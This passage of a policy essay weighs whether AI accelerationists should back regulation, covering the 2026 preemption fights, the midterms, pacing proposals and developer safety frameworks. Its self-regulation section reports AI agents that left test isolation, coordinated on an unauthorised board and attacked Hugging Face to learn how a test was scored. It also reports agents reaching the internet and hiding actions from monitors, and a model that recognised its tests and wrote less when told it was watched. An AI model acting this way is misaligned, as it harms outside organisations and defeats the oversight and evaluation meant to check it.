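Pressure on individual states has achieved more. Colorado replaced its law while facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the department supported another xAI lawsuit, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images. In February the White House told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI bill, which then died in the state senate.

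Fiefia's bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The heaviest duties fell on companies earning at least $500 million a year. The bill required no permission to release a model and would have delayed nothing, so the arguments about deaths, monopolies and China hardly apply to it. The administration could still say that such rules should be national, though that argument would be stronger if a national rule existed.

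The Justice Department's approach has changed somewhat. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced an AI task force in January 2026, apparently the one Trump's order required. In November the department folded it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which will coordinate the department's AI lawsuits and advise on laws that avoid "burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). But one of the officials named to lead the new task force also wants more routine reporting of AI's risks and pressure on companies to maintain internal safeguards, ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports.

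Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead with the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trump could veto it. In early December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

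## Regulation as a way to keep progress going

Accelerationists who are sure that AI will never kill everyone may still have a reason to want some regulation. If AI causes enough accidents, or just enough anger, voters will demand rules much harsher than any the industry could have negotiated earlier. Passing a modest law before then might prevent a ban. The aim of regulation, on this argument, is to avoid a reversible loss, in which people survive but stop AI development or slow it severely.

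Unlike the argument about extinction, this one makes political predictions that events can test within a few years.

### Leicht's case against stalling

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues in his April 2026 essay *Failing the Future* that American accelerationists are delaying regulation but losing in every other way. He says they have mostly asked the government to do nothing, for example by seeking a block on state AI laws with no federal law to replace them. He thinks the result so far is a draw, with neither a block nor any substantial regulation. That is a poor result for a movement whose allies held the White House and both houses of Congress. He also thinks the draw can't last, because comprehensive regulation will come eventually.

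If he is right about that, accelerationists who stall are letting other people write the rules, because a lobbyist who insists that no law is necessary can't easily propose a better one. When an accident or a dramatic poll leads Congress to act, politicians will use whatever drafts already exist, and accelerationists will have had no part in writing them.

Stalling also leaves early harms unmanaged. Leicht estimates that an ability becomes widely available about nine months after the most advanced models acquire it. Anthropic's Mythos model had just shown extraordinary hacking skill, so he thought serious misuse was plausible before the 2028 presidential election. With no minimum rules, the least careful companies will keep causing scandals that turn people against the whole industry. People can see AI's harms more easily than they can trace benefits to it, so he expects each advance to reduce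 public support for the industry.

Finally, stalling leaves moderate politicians without a record to defend. Leicht expects populists in both parties to attack AI in the 2028 primaries. A moderate who has supported the industry will need to point to something Congress did about the risks. If Congress did nothing, the moderate will either abandon the industry or lose.

The FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor may now go ahead without her Republican co-author, which already gives some support to the claim about who writes the rules.

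Leicht's argument is weaker where it assumes that delay has little value in itself. An accelerationist who expects superintelligence by 2028 might regard stalling until then as a complete success, since a law passed in 2029 would come too late to matter. The argument is therefore most persuasive to people who expect AI to develop over a decade or more. People who expect much faster development have more reason to worry about extinction, because safety researchers would have less time and the machines would probably still depend on human labour.

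In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, Dean Ball argues that markets and lawsuits often deal badly with rare catastrophes, so some regulation would be necessary even if voters were calm. He also feared that once AI's dangers became visible "in a sufficiently photogenic way", policymakers would panic and regulate more strictly than he thinks necessary. He thinks Mythos may have ended denial as a strategy, at least among policymakers.

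### What Leicht would do instead

Leicht first wants the industry to work out what a moderate should say when an opponent in a primary debate calls for a pause because AI threatens lives and jobs. He admits he doesn't know the answer. The moderate would have to explain why the risks are worth taking and what the government would do about them. Leicht wants someone to draft an answer and test it on voters before a candidate needs it.

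Leicht then wants a law passed after the midterms. He thinks the industry should aim for one that helps moderates resist populists in 2028, even though its natural aim would be the least intrusive law it could get in 2027. That means a broader law that voters will recognise as regulation of technology companies. He expects it to include at least an active labour policy and some third-party oversight. The industry would also have to stop fighting every clause, because moderates need to be able to sponsor the law and campaign on it.

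His last proposal is that accelerationists spend less on attacking candidates and more on supporting moderates in both parties. He doesn't expect the existing groups to change, so he hopes new donors will set up rivals to them. He sees one encouraging sign in OpenAI's Industrial Policy Blueprint, which combines light rules for developers with measures such as transfer payments and shorter working weeks. But he thinks it may be cover for lobbying that continues as before.

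In November, Leicht applied similar reasoning to pacing. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) predicts that policymakers will try to control the speed of AI development in the near future, either because they hear that AI is improving itself or because harmful incidents keep happening. Nobody has worked out how to do this yet, and he thinks policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody does. He prefers pacing to a pause because it would let developers speed up again whenever society could cope.

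### How slowing down could be faster

Technology writer Venkatesh Rao presents pacing as an accelerationist policy in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), an essay published in his newsletter the day after Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a saying popular among soldiers. A soldier who reloads smoothly finishes before one who hurries and drops the magazine. Applied to AI, the saying implies that pacing could raise the average speed of progress by preventing interruptions.

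A simple model can test this. Suppose development runs for $A$ years on average before a serious accident, after which the government freezes it for $F$ years. If a rule reduces the speed of development by a fraction $c$, the long-run average speed, as a share of full speed, is

$$(1-c)\,\frac{A}{A+F}$$

The table uses invented numbers. Each rule reduces speed by 5%.

| Policy | Years between accidents | Length of freeze | Average speed |
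|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 3 years | 63% |
| Rule that halves the number of accidents | 10 | 3 years | 73% |
| Rule that prevents no accidents but calms the public | 5 | 1 year | 79% |
| Rule that does neither | 5 | 3 years | 59% |

The rule that halves the number of accidents would still be worthwhile if it slowed development by almost 19%. But if the freeze after an accident lasted only a month, developers without a rule would average 98% of full speed, and the same rule would be a mistake if it slowed them by 5%. So Rao's slogan is true if the public reaction is long and severe and the rule makes it rarer or shorter.

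An accelerationist who cares only about average speed would prefer the rule in the third row, which prevents no accidents. This is a problem for anyone who hopes this argument will make AI safer.

### Reasons for keeping calm

James Pethokoukis, who writes for readers who favour growth and technological progress, responds to Leicht in *Regulate AI now—or else?*. He accepts that AI polls badly and that there is real political pressure to regulate it, but he thinks there is also a good case for keeping calm.

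An accelerationist might agree for several reasons. A law written to relieve pressure will probably address whatever has frightened people most recently. It may also fail to relieve the pressure, since auditing a language model won't satisfy voters who are angry about electricity bills. And a modest law can lead to a strict one, because it creates an agency whose officials may ask for more power. But Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a lighter one, so stricter regulation isn't inevitable.

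Leicht also opposes haste, and wants the industry to prepare a law early so that Congress won't have to improvise one in a panic. Whether that is wise depends largely on where public opinion is going. If hostility to AI is growing, the industry will get a worse deal next year than it could get now, but if hostility has peaked, the industry would do better to wait.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

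Nuclear power is a warning for accelerationists, because an accident helped to stop the American industry from expanding for three decades. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, no deaths have been confirmed, and most studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission nevertheless held back new operating licences until the following year and ordered expensive changes to plants, including many still under construction. It approved no construction of new reactors between 1978 and 2012.

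However, the industry was already in decline before the accident made things worse. Growth in demand for electricity had slowed, borrowing had become expensive, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. The number of working reactors still rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, because utilities finished many of the plants they had started.

Nuclear power was also already regulated. Congress had voted in 1974 to set up the commission, separating safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. The industry still faced a backlash, so early regulation does not reliably prevent one. A supporter of Leicht could say that these were the wrong rules, but would then need to show that modest AI rules would be the right ones.

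AI differs from nuclear power in ways that could make a backlash less damaging. A utility that couldn't build a reactor could burn coal or gas and supply the same electricity, whereas no other technology does everything companies want from AI. Developers can also train models in another country. Data centres are more like reactors, though, because they are large buildings that need local permission and a lot of investment before they bring in revenue.

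### Safety rules and the growth of aviation

Aviation is a better precedent for accelerationists who want regulation. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the federal government licensed pilots and certified aircraft. Industry leaders had asked for the law because they thought aviation couldn't grow into a large business until the government made it safer. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration.

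Air travel grew under strict safety rules. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers worldwide in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, while fatal accidents fell from roughly six per million flights to about 0.5.

The history also shows that safety rules can exist without rules that protect established companies. Stigler criticised the American board that controlled airline routes and fares because it kept out new airlines. In 1978 Congress began to remove those controls but kept the safety rules. Accelerationists could likewise ask for safety tests for powerful AI models and no limit on how many companies may build them.

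An established regulator can also keep the response to an accident narrow. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, regulators grounded that model and let other airliners keep flying. This resembles the third row of the table, where the accident still happens but the freeze is short. (The American regulator had let Boeing do much of the safety certification itself, so the case is also a warning about relying on companies to check their own products.)

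None of this shows that the rules caused the growth. Jet engines, rising incomes and cheaper fares probably explain most of it, and the rules may just have done little to prevent it. Airlines also have an unusually strong incentive to be safe, because a crash kills their own customers, while many of AI's victims will never have used the product. Most importantly, aviation became safer partly because investigators could study the wreckage and change the rules for later flights, which nobody could do after a disaster that neither humans nor machines survived.

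### What voters did in 2026

By the November midterms, many voters shared the hostility Leicht had described. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). The article also reports that public concern had grown during the year amid opposition to data centres and a series of hacks that used AI. Leicht had expected serious misuse to be plausible by 2028, which may have been too late.

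Nazzaro and Frazin report more results from the same poll in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Data centres were crucial to 23% of voters and a major factor for another 33%, and 76% would oppose one in their own community. Still, voters cared more about the economy, corruption and the state of democracy.

The accelerationists' main political fund, Leading the Future, had planned to make politicians afraid of regulating AI. Its first major target was Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI safety law, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. The fund spent $8 million against him. Public First, which favours stricter regulation and is partly funded by Anthropic, spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June.

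The victory had other drawbacks. Leicht had warned in April that attacking such a moderate politician would raise his profile and bring in money for the other side, whether or not he lost. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation after the company's employees protested, and that the fund's only named Democratic donor later distanced himself from it.

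The totals for the whole election are harder to interpret.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future has the better record, but many of its candidates ran in safe seats. An Intercept analysis cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) found that the two largest AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Industry spending in difficult races could fail badly. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a fund closely linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into Republican Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina,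 where she lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points.

The money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI regulations that the fund's donors opposed. A Republican lobbyist told Miller and colleagues that the message "beat China" had not resonated where it needed to, a further disappointment for accelerationists who care mainly about national advantage.

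Data centres did worst of all in the midterms. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by a group of survey researchers, says voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who had taken a hard line against them also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

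The Texas race is a test of whether concessions work. Governor Greg Abbott had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the halt existed "in name only", promised a moratorium and won. Leicht could say Abbott moved too late for anyone to believe him. Someone who prefers to keep calm could say he gave the critics much of what they wanted and gained nothing. One race can't decide between these explanations, especially in a year when Republicans did badly across the country.

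So the elections support Leicht's claims that anger was growing and that political spending couldn't contain it. They don't show that a modest safety law would have prevented the anger. In an August survey by the same researchers, 65% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. A law requiring developers to test their models would not have addressed noise or water use.

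Stalling may also last longer than Leicht expects, because Leading the Future may be able to block regulation even if it can't make it unpopular. A spokesman for the fund points out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passes.

### Popular rules and the danger of mutual loss

An accelerationist who regulates to avoid a backlash will concentrate on frequent, visible harms, because people must see a harm and survive it to become angry about it. The rules that would reduce the chance of losing both humans and machines may be quite different.

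| Rule | What voters would notice | Effect on the chance of mutual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on local data centres | Less noise and less strain on water and power | May slow the race if companies can't build elsewhere, but makes no model safer |
| Safety rules for children's chatbots | A safer product at home | Almost none |
| Help for workers who lose their jobs | Money and training | Almost none |
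| Outside audits of the leading developers | Little, unless an audit causes a scandal | Could reveal dangerous abilities or poor containment |
| Tests of whether unreleased models could help engineer a disease | Nothing | Addresses one of the more plausible routes to extinction |

A popular rule could give false reassurance, just as a captured one could. If Congress protected children and restricted data centres, politicians would lose their main reason to examine what developers were doing with unreleased models. Accelerationists who wanted only to avoid a backlash would consider this a success until a catastrophe happened.

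The two aims overlap in places. The third-party oversight that Leicht wants could both reassure voters and find dangerous systems. Ball's argument directly supports rules against catastrophic risks, because a catastrophe that humanity survived would cause the strongest backlash. The new Congress will also include people interested in less visible rules. Celeste Maloy, a Republican whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

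Combining such rules with popular measures might help them pass. A bill that protected children and helped displaced workers could also require audits and tests for dangerous abilities, and many legislators would vote for the whole package. But if its sponsors had to give something up to reach 60 votes in the Senate, the tests would be the easiest part to drop, because few voters would notice.

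## What self-regulation has and has not achieved

In 2026 the leading AI developers paused some of their most valuable work several times, although no law required it. They also let outside evaluators into their offices and signed a safety accord at the White House. If companies can restrain themselves this well, an accelerationist has little reason to accept laws too. To judge whether they can, we need to know what prompted each pause and how many of their promises the companies had kept by early December.

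### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for deciding which safeguards a model needs before continuing to train it or releasing it. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

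The developer first sets a capability threshold, which is an ability that would make a catastrophe much more likely, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon. It then tests each new model for that ability. If the model has it, or the tests can't rule that out, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers (AI systems that watch for dangerous questions and answers), limits on who can use the model, and security against theft. Managers review the test results and safeguards, then decide whether to release the model.

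OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, follows much the same plan. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for hacking in September 2026.

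The hard step in self-regulation is testing whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of changes to the policy that, on 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, which then meant fully automating the work of a junior remote researcher. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it removed that threshold, along with a promise to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risks of a model that crossed it. The remaining threshold is higher and requires a model to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

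Crossing even this threshold would not require Anthropic to stop anything. The company promises only to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims that it does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold. METR found that AI development at the company had accelerated to about double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

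Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering its public models and some that it uses only internally. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers an extremely capable model and is heavily redacted. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, can also request an outside review. Without one, as Williams and Freund point out, the company is evaluating itself.

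### Promises that depend on rivals

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version of Anthropic's policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outran its safety measures. Many readers took this as a promise to stop.

Anthropic's pledge to pause always had an exception. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, in which a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The October 2024 version was much broader. The company might lower its safeguards if any rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, and it would then press the US government to act. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the pledge. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take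 the lead. It also thought the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, though he notes that it could always revise the policy. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy replies that if the promise had depended on rivals all along, Anthropic could have said so directly. The critic has the stronger argument, since few people look in a footnote for the meaning of a pledge. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were less troubled after studying the change, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

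The rewrite also changed Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards for future models and would weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. If two companies both follow the old rule, they start with strong safeguards and keep them. If both follow the new rule, they stay at the weaker level, even though they may be just as willing to cooperate. Anthropic has kept its existing safeguards and promises to try to match any rival's better ones if the cost is similar. That could lead every company to strengthen its safeguards, but only if one of them does so first.

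In 2025, OpenAI gave itself a similar exception, which lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." Her paraphrase leaves out OpenAI's conditions. The company must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

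### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. According to METR's August report, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

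Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI had a safety framework and monitoring, but by its own account it did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

Mother Jones reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outside inquiry consisted of two METR researchers and one from another non-profit, who had two days on site at first and six in total. Reading 70,000 messages and files at one a minute would take one person about 146 eight-hour days, and the three researchers had 18 working days between them. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of the team, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

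California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the July attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that number yet. But OpenAI itself has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests that the July attack was not an isolated event.

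### What the pauses stopped

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August and moved resources into safety. It stopped reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and held back its largest planned training run. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, and at the end of August it said it had paused some riskier training.

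OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Reuters then reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

| Decision | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models due for release | Two weeks |
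| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date reported |

OpenAI's pause in September led to concrete security fixes. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and they did. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut the training environments off from the internet and then resumed training. One of the flaws was in Brotli,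 a widely used program for compressing data, so other companies benefited too.

OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But in a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this.

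It is hard to say how much the pauses set OpenAI back. If a rival was improving twice as fast as before, as METR thinks Anthropic was, it could make 22 days of progress at the old rate during an eleven-day pause. Rodriguez expects pauses to set companies back further as AI does more of the research. The damage in 2026 was evidently bearable, though, since OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the run it had held back.

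### Testing a model that recognises the test

Rodriguez thinks OpenAI should not have released Astra on the evidence it had. She says safety testers found that the model could tell about half the time that they were testing it. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, it wrote much less. She says OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

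This is her summary of the testers' findings, and it is less certain than the findings would be. "Couldn't tell whether it was safe" is also different from "found that it was dangerous". If a model recognises half its tests, the other half may still be informative. Suppose a badly behaved model would misbehave in 10% of the tests it failed to recognise. Over 50 such tests, the chance of it never misbehaving would be $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

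But the calculation holds only if the model is as likely to recognise one test as another. A test of whether it would escape or sabotage its successor may look much more artificial than a test of whether it deletes the wrong file. If it recognised every escape and sabotage test, OpenAI could get 50 clean results on the others and learn nothing about the behaviour that could kill people. Testers would normally read the model's chain of thought to find out which tests it had recognised, but Rodriguez says this method was failing too.

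So a safety framework can work as designed and still allow a release that nobody can properly justify. When the evidence is inconclusive, the developer decides what to do, and it has a product it wants to release.

### Slowing down together

One supporter of *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter on preparing to slow down, argues in *We Should Slow Down* that the two leading companies must keep moving to justify their valuations, so only government can make them slow down.

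Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps, starting with the companies themselves, according to a summary by Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Developers would first admit independent evaluators. American developers would then coordinate their pace with each other and with developers in other democracies. Finally, countries, including China, would coordinate to some extent. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. The governments were less supportive. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

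A company can take the first step alone, but the second raises an antitrust question because American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. If two bakeries agree to bake less bread, the price rises and neither has to worry about losing customers to the other. Two AI developers that agreed to delay their next models would also be withholding something that competition would have made them sell.

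A good motive may not protect companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and told the engineers to take it to Congress. Encouragement from officials isn't a reliable defence either. In 1940 the Court held that tacit government approval gave no immunity to oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol.

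Other kinds of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Companies that warn each other about a security flaw, or agree on a way to test for one, don't necessarily reduce what they sell, and courts can weigh the benefits. The legal risk is greatest for the part of Amodei's plan that would slow the race, which is why Hammond proposes a narrow exemption and Sacks complains that the companies want a cartel.

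### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company will monitor its models during training and use, to catch dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and to stop models hacking other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will also examine them. A board committee will then review whether the company is complying.

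The accord is a plan for supervising AI development. It does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so it avoids most of the antitrust problem.

The accord is voluntary, with no licence that an official could withdraw and no fine for a company that ignores it. A company that falsely claimed to comply might face a lawsuit for deceiving the public, but it could avoid that risk by no longer claiming to comply. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

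Nine weeks after the signing, the companies had mostly agreed on when to begin. Officials met them on 3 December to set dates, as CNA reports in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would monitor its models by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees "will aim" to meet by then too.

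An auditor is useful only if it knows what to look for and is free to report what it finds. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. Financial auditors work to common standards, and regulators can punish them for bad work. Under a one-page accord, a company could choose a lenient auditor and still say it had hired one.

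### Evaluators inside the companies

The most concrete result of 2026 is that outsiders now work inside the two leading developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team the same kind of access as its own employees. OpenAI announced its programme a month later, with four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), and the terms differ a great deal.

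| Evaluator | Host | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six people | Anthropic | Internal tools and systems much like those of the company's own risk teams | Its own assessments without approval, apart from limited redactions |
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential evidence |
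| Transluce, six weeks | OpenAI | Pre-approved models, safety documents and researchers | An independent account of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, within agreed limits | Terms less clear |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The insides of models during training | What it learns, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the strongest position of any evaluator at Anthropic. Its staff have company laptops and office space, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that redactions can cover only things such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may also tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. No other evaluator has this arrangement.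 SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

METR can only publish, and Anthropic could ask it to leave. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors inside large banks. The comparison is slightly generous, because a bank inspector works for a government that can order the bank to change.

In September, Altman promised assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI, but the access they received is narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, points out that the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list, as Boise State Public Radio reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be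 enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks people should be glad the pilot is happening but recognise that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because although calling it a first phase leaves room for improvement, OpenAI had not kept the September promise by early December. Apollo did win one valuable right. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can explain such limits publicly, so readers will at least know where the gaps are.

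Most results will take time. A four-month assessment that began in mid-November would end in mid-March 2027, and a model can go from training to release in less time.

METR's November report on Anthropic gives some idea of what to expect, although METR began that work earlier and under a separate agreement. METR disclosed the unflattering fact that Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic redacted a lot, including some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risks. McCandlish said that publishing them would show rivals how to go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions still keep important evidence from the public.

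### Restraint before and after harm

Defenders of self-regulation can fairly say that it was faster than any legislature. OpenAI stopped training in September without a hearing or court order, and within 11 days it had found and fixed serious flaws. No regulator could easily have ordered such specific work. *We Should Slow Down* therefore goes too far in claiming that only government can slow the companies.

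Critics usually say that companies act only after something has gone wrong. That was true of OpenAI's two training pauses, one of which followed an attack on another company. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, before any customer had used it, and Anthropic built costly protections against biological misuse before anyone had used its models to cause a disaster. An accelerationist who wants to avoid laws should emphasize these two cases over the pauses, because restraint that begins only after harm would come too late if the harm left no survivors.

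Competition is the more serious difficulty. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge because rivals had not made equivalent promises. This was five months before the Hugging Face attack, when keeping the pledge still required no sacrifice. Once OpenAI had to write down the terms of its evaluators' access, it gave them less than Altman had promised. Both commitments weakened as they came closer to interfering with the company's business.

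The pauses that did happen were also small compared with what safety might require. OpenAI stopped for 11 days to repair containment, a problem its engineers knew how to work on. In Bostrom's model, the best wait is often months or years, and the problem might be one that nobody knows how to solve, such as identifying the real goals of a model that can tell when it is being tested. No developer has yet held back for that long while a rival kept going, and the companies don't seem confident that they would. Anthropic said it dropped its pledge because a careful company that stopped alone would lose its place to a less careful one. An accelerationist who believes that has accepted most of the case for rules that bind everyone.

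## Laws and institutions that could limit the danger without stopping progress

An accelerationist who accepts that some rule is worth having can compare proposals by which danger they reduce, how much useful work they delay, and which objection to regulation they answer. The two dangers are a catastrophe that destroys humans and machines together, and a takeover by machines that carry on nothing of value. There are six kinds of proposal, and legislators have already passed some of them.

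### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability lets developers choose their own precautions, as Sacks wants, but a court can't collect more than a company owns. Compulsory insurance would cover some of the damage a company couldn't pay for. A law might let a company release a powerful model only if it held a policy covering, say, $10 billion of damage. Because the insurer would have to pay if the company's safeguards failed, it would inspect them and charge careful companies less. The United States has done something similar with nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator buys a set amount of private insurance, all operators contribute if an accident costs more, and the law caps the industry's total liability, now at about $16 billion.

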